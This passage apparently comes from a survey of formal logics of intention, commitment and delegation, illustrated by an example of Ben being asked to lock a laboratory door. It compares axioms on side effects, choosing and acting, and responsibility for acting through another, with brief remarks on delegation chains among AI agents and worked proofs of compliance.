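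Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude with its own arrows, because Bratman argued that it can't be reduced to belief and desire. Each of their worlds is a tree with one past and many possible futures. The branches represent the agent's options, and separate trees represent its uncertainty. If Ben doesn't know whether the porter has already been round, his belief arrows lead to two trees, each with one branch where he goes to the door and another where he goes home. For every tree that fits his beliefs, there must be one that fits his goals and has the same branches or fewer. For every tree that fits his goals, there must likewise be one that fits his intentions, so forming an intention amounts to removing branches.

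Because intention is now separate from commitment, Rao and Georgeff can describe agents that hold on to their intentions more or less firmly. With $\mathsf{A}$ for "in every possible future" and $\mathsf{E}$ for "in some possible future", the axiom for *single-minded* commitment is

$$\mathsf{Intend}\,\mathsf{A}\Diamond\varphi \to \mathsf{A}\big(\mathsf{Intend}\,\mathsf{A}\Diamond\varphi\ \,\mathsf{U}\,\ (\mathsf{Bel}\,\varphi\vee\neg\mathsf{Bel}\,\mathsf{E}\Diamond\varphi)\big).$$

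Suppose Ben intends at five to lock the door, but by half past five he no longer intends to. The conclusions an observer can draw depend on Ben's type of commitment.

| Commitment | Ben can have dropped the intention only if he … |
|---|---|
| Blind (Rao and Georgeff) | came to believe the door was locked |
| Persistent goal (Cohen and Levesque) | came to believe that it was locked or never would be |
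| Single-minded (Rao and Georgeff) | came to believe that it was locked, or stopped believing that it could be |
| Open-minded (Rao and Georgeff) | came to believe that it was locked, or stopped having it as a goal |
| Persistent goal with an escape clause | came to believe that it was locked or never would be, or met the extra condition |

If Ben is open-minded, the observer learns almost nothing from his giving up. The definitions also don't specify how hard he would have tried. Meyer and colleagues discuss Bretier and Sadek's stronger definition, which commits an agent to every means it believes would work. They object that this could commit someone who intends to visit Paris to stealing a car during a train strike. So the observer shouldn't conclude that Ben never intended to lock up just because he didn't break a window to reach the key.

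Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has done what it intended. They assume that every agent drops each intention at some point, and a blindly committed agent can do so only when it believes it has succeeded. Ben's belief that the door is locked may be false, so to prove that it gets locked, they have to assume that his beliefs are true. They admit that the proof also never uses the connection between intending and acting, so it would still apply if Ben stayed in his chair until he came to believe that the door was locked. They therefore prove a further theorem for single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and keep their relevant beliefs along the way.

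An agent's confidence in its own plan can undermine the plan. In the Little Nell problem, which Drew McDermott posed in 1982, a rescuer intends to save a girl in mortal danger. He is sure he will succeed, so he infers that she will be safe and drops his intention because she no longer needs him. Ben could drop his intention to lock the door by the same reasoning. With branching time, he needs to believe only that he locks the door in some possible future, which gives him no reason to drop the intention. Work on the problem has continued, and *The little nell problem* (Thomason, 2018) proposes another solution.

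### Ability and agency

KARO, a framework by van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer, is named after knowledge, ability, result and opportunity. Its definition of intention concerns what the agent knows it can do. In the version that Meyer and colleagues present, an agent *possibly intends* to do $\alpha$ with result $\varphi$ when

$$\mathsf{I}(\alpha,\varphi) \;=\; \mathsf{Can}(\alpha,\varphi)\wedge\mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{G}\,\varphi.$$

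Here $\mathsf{Can}$ means that the agent knows it has the ability and opportunity to do $\alpha$ with that result. $\mathsf{K}$ means "knows", and $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is a goal: it isn't true yet, the agent desires it, and some sequence of actions open to the agent would bring it about.

Ben becomes committed to an action he possibly intends only when he puts it on his *agenda*, and he can't take it off while he still possibly intends it. If the agenda contains "walk to the door, then turn the key", he is committed to walking to the door, and he knows that once he arrives he will be committed to turning the key. Persistence therefore depends on rules about how an agent can change its agenda now, whereas Cohen and Levesque's definition refers to a future that may be infinitely long, which is harder to compute with.

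Intention in KARO depends on knowledge, and knowledge has to be true, so an intention can't rest on a mistake about what is possible. Suppose Ann gives Ben the wrong key and he sets off to lock the door with it. He doesn't know that turning this key can lock the door, so in KARO he doesn't intend to lock it that way. Cohen and Levesque's definition requires only that he believes he will succeed, so it suits an observer who wants to give Ben credit for an honest attempt.

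Other logics leave out the key. In stit logic, short for "seeing to it that", $[\text{Ben stit}]\,locked$ is true if the door is locked in every course of events compatible with Ben's present choice. (The *deliberative* version also requires that the door wasn't certain to be locked whatever he did.) So if the worn bolt sometimes slips, Ben doesn't see to it that the door is locked, even on an evening when the bolt catches.

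*From BDI and stit to bdi-stit logic* (Semmling and Wansing, 2008) adds belief, desire and intention to stit logic so that agents can have attitudes towards their own agency. An observer can then distinguish Ben's intention that the door be locked, which the porter could satisfy, from his intention to see to it himself, without needing to know how Ben would do it.

Their logic also requires less consistency. It represents belief by a collection of propositions the agent accepts, so Ben can believe both that the door is locked and that it isn't, as long as he doesn't believe the single proposition that it is both locked and not locked. Two intentions cannot contradict each other, but three can conflict when taken together. For example, Ben might intend to lock the door, to give Cara the key if he locks it, and not to give Cara the key.

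This makes bdi-stit good for describing muddled people but poor for drawing conclusions about them. Meyer and colleagues point out that Semmling and Wansing don't study how the attitudes interact with seeing to it that something is the case. So the observer can't derive that Ben does what he intends, or that he intended what he does.

### Side effects

Suppose Ben intends to lock the door and believes that this will shut out Cara, who has left her key on her desk. Most people would deny that he intends to shut her out. A logic in which he does intend it would give wrong results for some requests. Suppose Ann had asked Ben to keep Cara out, but he never heard the request and locked the door only to protect the equipment. Under that logic, he would reach grade 4 for Ann's request because of a side effect he may regret.

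Cohen and Levesque's logic allows this to happen in some cases. Every future that fits Ben's preferences must also fit his beliefs. So if he prefers that the door be locked, and believes that locking it shuts Cara out, he must prefer that Cara be shut out. Cohen and Levesque keep this preference from becoming an intention by arguing that his belief might change over time. He might learn that Cara has a spare key, for example, and stop believing that she will be shut out. He would then no longer need to prefer that she be shut out.

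Rao and Georgeff object that this doesn't help if the belief never changes. If Ben keeps believing, until he locks the door, that locking it will shut Cara out, then he has a persistent goal of shutting her out.

Rao and Georgeff's solution is to let some goal and intention worlds lie outside the agent's beliefs. Every belief world needs a matching goal world, but not the other way round. Ben's intention worlds can therefore include one in which the door is locked and Cara gets in, even though he is certain this won't happen. Since she isn't shut out in *every* intention world, he doesn't intend to shut her out. He can still plan around his belief that she will be shut out, for example by leaving her a note. In another paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, they acknowledge that the resulting logic captures only a weak form of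 Bratman's asymmetry thesis. The thesis is that it is irrational to intend what you believe you won't do, but not irrational to intend something without believing you will do it.

Longin and Nguyen's logic avoids the problem in a similar way, because it requires only that some world fit both Ben's choices and his beliefs. Suppose two worlds fit his choices. Turning the key locks the door in both, but Cara is shut out in $u$ and gets in anyway in $v$. Only $u$ fits his beliefs. He has then chosen to lock the door without choosing to shut Cara out. But he can't have chosen to lock the door *and* let Cara in, since that fails in $u$. The observer can therefore prove that Ben did not choose to let her in, but not that he meant to shut her out.

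In KARO, Ben may know that he can shut Cara out by turning the key, but shutting her out isn't one of his goals unless he wants to do it. Bdi-stit has no axiom for deriving his intentions from his beliefs.

All these logics still have trouble with side effects that follow by logic alone. If Ben intends that *nobody* can get in, the axioms imply that he also intends that Cara can't. The result again depends a lot on how the observer writes the request. Meyer and colleagues report that Su and colleagues designed a logic of preference to keep side effects out. The drawback is that an agent can prefer "the door is locked and the lights are off" without preferring that the door is locked.

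It may be better to use a separate word for what Ben does to Cara. In a version of stit logic in which actions take effect at the next moment, one can write that Ben *knowingly* sees to it that Cara is shut out. This follows if he knowingly locks the door and knows that a locked door is bound to shut her out. The observer can then hold him responsible for knowingly shutting her out without having to say that he intended it.

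### From choosing to doing

Three of Longin and Nguyen's axioms connect what Ben believes, what he chooses and what he does. Written for Ben and the key, they are:

$$\text{IntAct1:}\quad (\mathsf{Choice}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\top \wedge \neg\mathsf{After}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\bot)\to\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\top$$

$$\text{IntAct2:}\quad \mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\top\to\mathsf{Choice}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:turn}}\top$$

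$$\text{Weak realism:}\quad \mathsf{Bel}_{\text{Ben}}\,\varphi\to\neg\mathsf{Choice}_{\text{Ben}}\,\neg\varphi$$

If Ben chooses to turn the key and is able to, he is about to turn it (IntAct1). If he is about to turn it, he has chosen to (IntAct2). He doesn't choose anything he believes to be false or impossible (weak realism).

IntAct1 rules out weakness of will. Suppose Ben has his hand on the key, resolves to turn it, and goes back to chatting with a friend instead. He could have turned it and didn't, so by IntAct1 he hadn't chosen to. The axiom is easier to accept because it covers only the next action. Ben may have intended at five to lock up at six and no longer choose to at six. But then the observer can't tell weakness of will from a change of mind, and so can't treat it more leniently. Rao and Georgeff have a similar axiom, on which an agent at least attempts any simple action it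 intends to do now. Meyer and colleagues find this rather strict, since the agent might only want to postpone the action.

Slips, such as the sleeve that catches on the key or a hand that reaches for the wrong key, are a problem for IntAct2. Suppose there are two keys on the wall, one for the door and one for the alarm, and Ben turns the alarm key while meaning to turn the door key. By IntAct2 he chose to turn the alarm key, and because he is infallible about his choices, he also believes that he chose it. By IntAct1 he can't have chosen to turn the door key, since he could have turned it and didn't. The observer can avoid these conclusions by describing the action more coarsely. If the action is just "turn the key on the left", Ben did choose it, and his mistake was about what it would do.

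Habit fits IntAct2 better, as long as "chosen" doesn't imply "thought about". Bratman distinguished intentions for the future from intentions that accompany an action, and if Ben locks up out of habit, he may have only the second kind. So an observer who proves grade 3 from IntAct2 hasn't proved that Ben made a decision. But Rao and Georgeff's axioms don't allow Ben to take his hand off the key and then wonder whether he has turned it, because their agents believe that a simple action has happened as soon as it has.

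On the other hand, Rao and Georgeff have no counterpart to IntAct2, and they say explicitly that their agents may do things they don't intend. This allows for the cases of the sleeve and the wrong key, but an observer using their logic cannot prove grade 3 just by watching Ben turn the key. The observer must add the premise that he turned it on purpose that evening. This seems more honest for a case like Ben's, because the premise is stated explicitly and can be challenged.

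Weak realism handles habitual actions well. During a power cut, Ben might press the button of an electronic lock out of habit, although he knows the lock isn't working. He chose to press the button, but weak realism implies that he didn't choose to lock the door by pressing it, which seems right. If he only suspects that the lock isn't working, then under weak realism he can press the button in order to lock the door. Rao and Georgeff's theory is stricter, since its agents can intend only what they believe to be an option. Under their theory, if Ben had doubts about the lock, he could intend to press the button but not to lock the door.

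Weak realism and IntAct2 together have the strange consequence that whenever an agent believes he isn't about to do something, he is right. If Ben believes he isn't about to turn the alarm key, then by weak realism he hasn't chosen to turn it, and so by IntAct2 he isn't about to. The logic therefore rules out a case where Ben is certain he isn't about to touch the alarm and then knocks it with his elbow.

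## When the request is delegated to someone else

Ann asks Ben to lock the laboratory door. Ben asks his colleague Cara to do it, and she does. Has Ben complied with Ann's request?

He scores no higher on the five grades than when the night porter locked the door first. He reaches grade 1 because the door is locked, but not grade 2, which requires him to turn the key himself. That seems harsh if he asked Cara to lock the door because Ann wanted it locked.

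The operator Do can't fix this. In Longin and Nguyen's logic, each world has at most one next world, whoever is acting. If Ben is whistling while Cara turns the key, $\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Ben:whistle}}\,locked$ is true, because he is about to whistle and the door will be locked afterwards. So Do can't distinguish Ben getting the door locked through Cara from Ben merely whistling while she locks it. The observer needs a way to write that Ben got the door locked.

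### Responsibility for a state and for an action

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, use two operators for responsibility. $\mathsf{S}_x A$ means that agent $x$ is responsible for achieving the state of affairs $A$, and $\mathsf{T}_x\,\alpha$ means that $x$ is responsible for the action $\alpha$ being done. Neither operator specifies how this happens, so $\mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,locked$ could be true because Ben turned the key, set a timer or asked Cara. A superscript marks who performs an action, so $turn^{\text{Cara}}$ means Cara turns the key, while plain $turn$ means somebody does.

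The success axiom, $\mathsf{S}_x A \to A$, means that an agent is responsible for $A$, in this sense, only if $A$ is true. If Cara forgets to lock the door, $\mathsf{S}_{\text{Cara}}\,locked$ and $\mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,locked$ are therefore both false. To blame either of them, the observer has to add a separate statement about who was obliged to do what.

Norman and Reed keep S and T separate because people can ask for a result without caring about the means, or for an action without caring about the result. Ann may want the door locked by any method, or she may want someone to turn the key to test the new bolt, whether or not the door ends up locked. In an earlier theory by Castelfranchi and Falcone, people delegate a task together with its goal, so Ann would always have to supply both.

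In the models, too, some worlds describe only states and others only events, and each step leads from a state through an event to another state. The axioms alone don't let the observer infer $\mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,locked$ from $\mathsf{T}_{\text{Ben}}\,turn$. Norman and Reed leave that link to a separate model of causes and effects, so the observer must add the premise that turning the key locks this door. The models also don't explain what makes Ben responsible. For each agent and world, they just list what that agent is responsible for, and these lists must obey the axioms.

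By default, someone who performs an action is responsible for it, except in cases such as diminished responsibility. So when Cara turns the key, the observer can normally conclude $\mathsf{T}_{\text{Cara}}\,turn$. The observer needs another principle to conclude that Ben is responsible.

### Acting through another

A legal maxim holds that whoever acts through another acts himself (*qui facit per alium facit per se*). The logician Brian Chellas made it into an axiom, and Norman and Reed adopt it in two versions:

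$$\mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{S}_{\text{Cara}}\,locked \to \mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,locked \qquad\qquad \mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{T}_{\text{Cara}}\,turn \to \mathsf{T}_{\text{Ben}}\,turn$$

If Ben is responsible for Cara being responsible for the locked door, then he is responsible for the locked door. The version on the right is the same rule for turning the key.

Norman and Reed list the version for states as an axiom, but it already follows from their other principles:

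| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\mathsf{S}_{\text{Cara}}\,locked \to locked$ | success axiom |
| 2 | $\mathsf{S}_{\text{Cara}}\,locked \leftrightarrow (\mathsf{S}_{\text{Cara}}\,locked \wedge locked)$ | from line 1, by the meaning of "and" |
| 3 | $\mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{S}_{\text{Cara}}\,locked \leftrightarrow \mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}(\mathsf{S}_{\text{Cara}}\,locked \wedge locked)$ | from line 2: provably equivalent formulas can replace each other inside S |
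| 4 | $\mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}(\mathsf{S}_{\text{Cara}}\,locked \wedge locked) \to \mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,locked$ | an agent responsible for two things together is responsible for each |
| 5 | $\mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{S}_{\text{Cara}}\,locked \to \mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,locked$ | from lines 3 and 4 |

Someone who rejects the conclusion will probably want to reject line 4. Chellas, in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* (1992), discusses an example from Nuel Belnap that counts against principles of this kind. A person who sees to it that an injured man gets a bandage has not seen to it that anyone is injured. Chellas replies that there is an injured man, and the person sees to it only that he gets a bandage. Even without this reply, the example does not count against line 4 in Ben's case, because the man was injured before anyone helped him, whereas the door was unlocked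 until Cara locked it.

The version for actions has to be an axiom. It can't be derived the same way, because $\mathsf{S}$ applies only to states, so $\mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,turn$ isn't a formula.

Both versions assume that Ben is responsible for what Cara does, but merely asking her doesn't establish that. Norman and Reed add a rule that lets the observer conclude $\mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{T}_{\text{Cara}}\,turn$ if Cara whole-heartedly satisfies Ben's request, which here means that she keeps to some plan for fulfilling it from the moment he makes it. The axiom then gives $\mathsf{T}_{\text{Ben}}\,turn$, so Ben has done what Ann asked, provided she asked only that the key be turned.

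This proof about Ben needs a premise about Cara's plans, and the observer can't see her plans any more than Ben's. The definition also doesn't require Cara to have heard Ben. Suppose she locks up at six every day and was already planning to do so when Ben made his request from the far end of the corridor, too far away for her to hear. She has kept to a plan that fulfils his request, so the rule credits Ben even though he had nothing to do with her locking up. Hamblin, whose idea this was, meant to exclude cases where people could say "it would have come about anyway". The observer can exclude them by requiring that Cara acted on Ben's request, which is grade 5 again, with Ben in Ann's place.

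The same steps apply to Ann. She asked Ben, so if he satisfies her request whole-heartedly, she is also responsible for the key being turned. Under these axioms, Cara acquires responsibility but Ben and Ann have it too, so delegation is not the transfer of responsibility that Norman and Reed describe.

Time makes the principle less straightforward. Ben asks at five and Cara locks up at six. Writing $\mathsf{F}$ for "at some point in a possible future", Norman and Reed accept

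$$\mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{S}_{\text{Cara}}\,locked \to \mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{F}\,locked$$

but are wary of the stronger conclusion $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,locked$. They give the example of a psychiatric consultant who releases a patient, who then goes home and murders his family. They suppose that the murders are possible if and only if the patient can be at home. On the weaker axiom, the consultant is responsible for its being *possible* that the family would be murdered, which might support a charge of negligence. On the stronger one, it is possible that the consultant will be responsible for the murders themselves. Norman and Reed argue that legal systems don't generally accept that.

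At five o'clock, the weaker axiom makes Ben responsible only for a possibility. To credit him with the locked door, the observer should wait until six and use the version without $\mathsf{F}$. This doesn't make the consultant guilty again, because the consultant never asked for the murders, so the rule about satisfied requests doesn't apply.

### The objection from independent choices

*In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff, 1993) proves that nobody can see to it that another agent sees to something. In its version of stit logic, Ben sees to it that the door is locked if an earlier choice of his guaranteed this and the door might otherwise have ended up unlocked. The paper also assumes that agents are independent, meaning that any choice open to Ben can be combined with any choice open to Cara at the same moment.

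Suppose that Ben does see to it that Cara sees to it that the door is locked. Chellas works through the possible times of Cara's choice:

- **Cara chooses after Ben.** Ben's choice has already guaranteed a locked door, so nothing she can still do would leave it unlocked. Her choice makes no difference, and she doesn't see to anything.
- **Cara chooses before Ben.** Her choice has already guaranteed the locked door, so Ben has nothing left to see to.
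- **They choose at the same moment.** By independence, Ben's choice could have occurred together with a different choice by Cara, under which she doesn't see to it that the door is locked. So his choice guarantees nothing about hers.

Norman and Reed write that Belnap and Perloff cannot accept the axioms for acting through another. But Chellas shows that the principle is trivially true in Belnap and Perloff's theory. Its "if" part is false for any two different agents, so they can accept the principle but never apply it to such a pair.

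Chellas finds it bizarre to deny that one agent can see to it that another sees to something, and suggests that the independence assumption may have to be dropped. But that assumption matters only when the agents choose simultaneously. Cara decides after Ben asks, so dropping it wouldn't help him.

Belnap and Perloff agree that the everyday sentence "Ben got Cara to lock the door" makes sense, but they think it means something else. In their example from *The Three Musketeers*, Queen Anne orders d'Artagnan to retrieve her diamond tags, and so sees to it that he is *obliged* to retrieve them. In another, Cardinal Richelieu sees to it that Monsieur Bonacieux either agrees to spy on his wife or goes back to his cell, which forces him to choose but doesn't determine his choice. Preventing someone from acting is easier. Ben can see to it that Cara *doesn't* lock the door by hiding the key.

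On one view, the content of any imperative is that the hearer sees to something. If Ann asks Ben to lock the door, and he asks Cara, who locks it, then Ben has not seen to it that the door is locked, because Cara could have refused. At most, he has seen to it that she is obliged to lock it, and a casual request between colleagues may not create even that obligation. For Norman and Reed, Ben is responsible for the locking and has complied.

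The disagreement is mostly about how much control responsibility requires. Belnap and Perloff require the agent to guarantee the result, but if the bolt is worn, Ben can't do that even when he turns the key himself. An observer who denies him credit for this reason when Cara does the locking would also have to deny him credit when he does it himself. Norman and Reed's weaker notion seems better for judging compliance, as long as the observer checks that Cara acted on Ben's request.

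### When Ann wants Ben to do it himself

Ann may have had a reason to ask Ben in particular. Perhaps only he knows how to make the worn bolt catch. Norman and Reed's notation lets her specify that she wants Ben himself to do it.

| What Ann asks of Ben | Formula | Cara turns the key because Ben asked her to |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the key yourself | $\mathsf{T}_{\text{Ben}}\,turn^{\text{Ben}}$ | Ben hasn't complied |
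| Make sure somebody turns the key | $\mathsf{T}_{\text{Ben}}\,turn$ | Ben has complied |
| Make sure the door is locked | $\mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,locked$ | Ben has complied, if the observer can also show that he is responsible for the result |
| Make sure somebody turns the key, but don't hand the job on | $\mathsf{T}_{\text{Ben}}\,turn \wedge \forall z\,\neg\mathsf{S}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{T}_z\,turn$ | Ben hasn't complied |

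The acting-through-another axiom yields $\mathsf{T}_{\text{Ben}}\,turn$ but never $\mathsf{T}_{\text{Ben}}\,turn^{\text{Ben}}$, so it can't turn Cara's action into Ben's own performance.

In the last row, $z$ stands for anyone other than Ben. Norman and Reed write the restriction this way because delegating isn't a single action that Ann could forbid. Ben could hand the job on with an order, a polite question or a glance at the key. The formula covers all of these because it rules out Ben being responsible for anyone else being responsible. Ben doesn't violate the restriction if somebody else had already asked Cara to lock up. Ann can also ask Ben to delegate, as when a customer tells a builder to find someone who can plaster properly.

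"Lock the door" could mean any of the first three, and the observer has to decide which. FIPA's standard for messages between software agents avoids this ambiguity because its requests name the agent who is to perform the action, so under that standard Ben hasn't complied.

### What Ben does when he delegates

The observer may also want to know whether Ben delegated the job at all or just mentioned the door where Cara could hear. Longin and Nguyen treat delegation as a speech act and give six conditions for it. They distinguish delegating by request from delegating by order, which the hearer can't refuse.

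| | By request | By order |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ben intends that Cara will turn the key so that the door gets locked | the same |
| B | He thinks it possible that she will turn it | the same |
| C | He intends to communicate to her that he is relying on her to turn it | the same |
| D | He intends to communicate that she now has permission | He intends to communicate that she is now obliged |
| E | He has the power and authority to permit it | He has the power and authority to oblige her |
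| F | Until now she was forbidden to turn it | Until now she wasn't obliged to turn it |

In the example of delegation by request, a car owner asks a mechanic to repair his car. The owner relies on the mechanic to do it and intends the mechanic to know this. Because he owns the car, he can also give the mechanic permission to repair it, which the mechanic didn't have before. The example for orders is a company president who sends an employee to represent the company at a meeting with journalists.

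Condition F applies more naturally to cars than to doors. In most laboratories anyone may lock up, so Ben's request to Cara would be an ordinary request, not a delegation. If only the day's keyholder may lock up, condition F is met, but condition E may fail because Ann may have allowed Ben to lock the door without allowing him to let others do it.

In the formal version, Ben relies on Cara if $\mathsf{Choice}_{\text{Ben}}\,\mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{Do}_{\text{Cara:turn}}\top$, where $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next moment". Longin and Nguyen prove that condition B follows from this definition. By weak realism, Ben can't choose what he believes won't happen, so if he relies on Cara, he must think it possible that she will act. But the formula omits the purpose in condition A. It requires Ben to want Cara to turn the key, but doesn't require him to want the door locked as a result, so it would also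 hold if he only wanted to see whether the key was stiff. Replacing $\top$ with *locked* would fix this.

Longin and Nguyen also report that neither kind of delegation implies the other and conclude that they are distinct acts, but one act can be both. In their logic, whatever is obligatory is permitted, so someone who orders a previously forbidden action meets every condition for delegating it by request. The company president does this, since they say that the employee had neither permission nor obligation to attend beforehand. The employee's freedom to refuse was supposed to separate the two kinds, but neither formula includes it.

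All six conditions concern Ben's attitudes, his authority and the rules in force beforehand, so they could all hold even if Cara never heard him. Longin and Nguyen criticise Norman and Reed for reducing delegation to the creation of an obligation, but leave the question of how an order creates one for later work. Longin and Nguyen's conditions help to show that Ben was trying to get the door locked through Cara, while Norman and Reed's axioms show when he gets credit for her locking it.

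### Longer chains

If Cara passes the job on to Dan, Norman and Reed's argument applies to each request in turn. If Dan satisfies Cara's request, she is responsible for the key being turned. If handing the job to Dan was her way of satisfying Ben's request, Ben is responsible too. With each further delegation, the observer has to make assumptions about one more person's plans.

Ben could also tell Cara and Dan that one of them should lock up. The obvious formula is $\mathsf{S}_{\text{Cara}}\,locked \vee \mathsf{S}_{\text{Dan}}\,locked$, where $\vee$ means "or". Norman and Reed find it too weak, because it is true if Cara locks the door and Dan goes home without giving it a thought. They prefer to make each of them responsible for the whole "or" statement:

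$$\mathsf{S}_{\text{Cara}}(\mathsf{S}_{\text{Cara}}\,locked \vee \mathsf{S}_{\text{Dan}}\,locked)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{S}_{\text{Dan}}(\mathsf{S}_{\text{Cara}}\,locked \vee \mathsf{S}_{\text{Dan}}\,locked)$$

Dan can meet his part by making sure that Cara does it, but he can't just leave.

Such chains are a practical problem for AI agents that pass parts of a task to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for handling them. It defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Delegation in this sense includes clear roles, boundaries and intent, and a way for the parties to establish trust. Unlike Longin and Nguyen's definition, which covers a single utterance, this one covers the whole arrangement, including what happens after the delegate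 accepts.

In their framework, an agent is responsible for everything it took on, even when a subcontractor is at fault. If Ben's request to Cara goes wrong, Ann holds Ben liable, and he can seek redress from Cara. This extends the principle of acting through another to failures, which the success axiom excludes from Norman and Reed's logic.

Tomašev and colleagues also address the problem of evidence when Ann can't check on Cara. Ben checks Cara's work and passes on her signed statement that she did it. Ann then has to verify Ben's own work and that he checked Cara's properly. An agent that delegates part of a task may pass on only the permissions that part needs. It may also need separate permission to grant permissions, the distinction that mattered for condition E. For very long chains, they suggest points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down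 the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority.

None of this guarantees that the last agent in the chain is doing what the first person wanted. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if each agent carries out any request that isn't plainly forbidden, small misunderstandings of intent can spread quickly down the chain. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper about AI assistants, Ferreira (2026) argues that the problem starts at the first handover, when an agent has to translate its mandate, the record of what its principal has authorised, into its own intentions, limits and priorities. "Take care of my travel" might become an intention to book trips, a cap on spending and a preference for punctuality. What the agent took on may differ from what the principal meant, and any difference affects everything the agent does later.

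Suppose again that Ann says "lock the door" because she wants nobody to get in overnight. Ben takes on the goal that the door be locked and asks Cara to turn the key. She takes on the goal of turning it, does so, and leaves the key in the outside of the lock. Cara has done exactly what Ben asked, because he asked, and by Norman and Reed's axioms Ben is responsible for the key being turned. Ferreira would measure the shortfall by comparing what was done with the best authorised action, judged by the mandate. But that requires an evaluator who knows what Ann meant, and neither Ann nor Ben mentioned keeping people out when making their requests.

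## A proof of compliance, step by step

The observer can argue from Ben's attitudes to what he is about to do, or from what he did back to his attitudes. The two derivations below illustrate both. They use Longin and Nguyen's axioms and some premises about Ben that Longin and Nguyen don't propose.

The last column of each table shows whether the observer saw the line in the trace, assumes it of all agents as an axiom, or attributes it to Ben. The trace is the record of actions and messages available to an outsider. The tables omit the subscripts because every formula is about Ben and the turning of the key.

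### Before Ben acts

Ann has just spoken, and Ben is standing by the door. Will he lock it?

| Line | Formula | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\mathsf{Bel}\,asked$ | premise | attributed to Ben |
| 2 | $\mathsf{Bel}\,asked\to\mathsf{Choice}\,\mathsf{Do}\,\top$ | premise (the adoption rule) | attributed to Ben |
| 3 | $\mathsf{Choice}\,\mathsf{Do}\,\top$ | 1, 2, modus ponens | lines 1 and 2 |
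| 4 | $\neg\mathsf{After}\,\bot$ | premise (Ben can turn the key) | attributed to Ben |
| 5 | $\mathsf{Choice}\,\mathsf{Do}\,\top\wedge\neg\mathsf{After}\,\bot$ | 3, 4, meaning of "and" | lines 1, 2 and 4 |
| 6 | $(\mathsf{Choice}\,\mathsf{Do}\,\top\wedge\neg\mathsf{After}\,\bot)\to\mathsf{Do}\,\top$ | axiom IntAct1 | assumed of all agents |
| 7 | $\mathsf{Do}\,\top$ | 5, 6, modus ponens | lines 1, 2, 4 and 6 |
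| 8 | $\mathsf{After}\,locked$ | premise (the lock works) | assumed about the lock |
| 9 | $(\mathsf{Do}\,\top\wedge\mathsf{After}\,locked)\to\mathsf{Do}\,locked$ | theorem | assumed of all agents |
| 10 | $\mathsf{Do}\,locked$ | 7, 8, 9, modus ponens | lines 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 |

Line 9 depends on an axiom linking Do to After: if Ben is about to turn the key with a certain result, then turning it could have that result. If the lock works, turning the key can't leave the door unlocked. So if Ben is about to turn it, he is about to turn it and lock the door.

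None of the premises is in the trace. The observer may have heard Ann ask, which is good evidence for line 1, but Ben might not have heard her if he was wearing headphones.

The adoption rule on line 2 connects Ann's request to Ben's will. It is a simplified version, for one person and one request, of the helpfulness that Cohen and Levesque describe. If it were an axiom covering everyone, no one able to act could refuse a request. If Cara also asked Ben not to turn the key, a matching rule for her request would require him to choose both to turn it and not to turn it. Axiom D forbids that, so the logic would imply that Ben can't believe he has received both requests, even though people often believe they have received conflicting requests.

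The proof reaches grade 3 but not grade 4, because line 3 is only about turning the key. Adding that Ben believes the lock works isn't enough because, as with Cara's exclusion, some of the worlds that fit his choices may not fit his beliefs, and the lock might fail in those worlds. The observer has to put the result into the adoption rule itself, as $\mathsf{Bel}\,asked\to\mathsf{Choice}\,\mathsf{Do}\,locked$. Line 3 still follows, since anyone who chooses to turn the key and lock the door chooses to turn the key.

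If Ben has the key in his hand and walks away, line 7 is false, so something above it must be false too. An observer who keeps IntAct1 must conclude that Ben didn't believe Ann had asked or that he doesn't do what she asks, but can't tell which just from seeing him walk away.

### After Ben has acted

Now the door is locked, and the observer wants to know why. The formulas again describe the moment just before Ben turned the key.

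| Line | Formula | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\mathsf{Do}\,locked$ | premise | seen in the trace |
| 2 | $\mathsf{Do}\,locked\to\mathsf{Do}\,\top$ | theorem of the K principles for Do | assumed of all agents |
| 3 | $\mathsf{Do}\,\top$ | 1, 2, modus ponens | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | $\mathsf{Do}\,\top\to\mathsf{Choice}\,\mathsf{Do}\,\top$ | axiom IntAct2 | assumed of all agents |
| 5 | $\mathsf{Choice}\,\mathsf{Do}\,\top$ | 3, 4, modus ponens | lines 1, 2 and 4 |
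| 6 | $\mathsf{Choice}\,\mathsf{Do}\,\top\to\mathsf{Bel}\,asked$ | premise (Ben would choose this only if he believed he had been asked) | attributed to Ben |
| 7 | $\mathsf{Bel}\,asked$ | 5, 6, modus ponens | lines 1, 2, 4 and 6 |

By line 5 the observer has proved grade 3 without attributing anything particular to Ben. The trace now also supports the earlier assumption that he could turn the key, since he did turn it.

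Grade 5 needs line 6, the converse of the adoption rule. Under the adoption rule, Ben turns the key whenever he believes Ann has asked. The observer can't infer from this rule and Ben's choice to turn the key that he believed she had asked, because he might also turn it to get his coat. The observer needs the adoption rule to predict that Ben will comply, but explaining what he did requires a rule about what he does when nobody asks.

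Line 7 doesn't establish that Ann really asked. For that the observer needs a record of her request.

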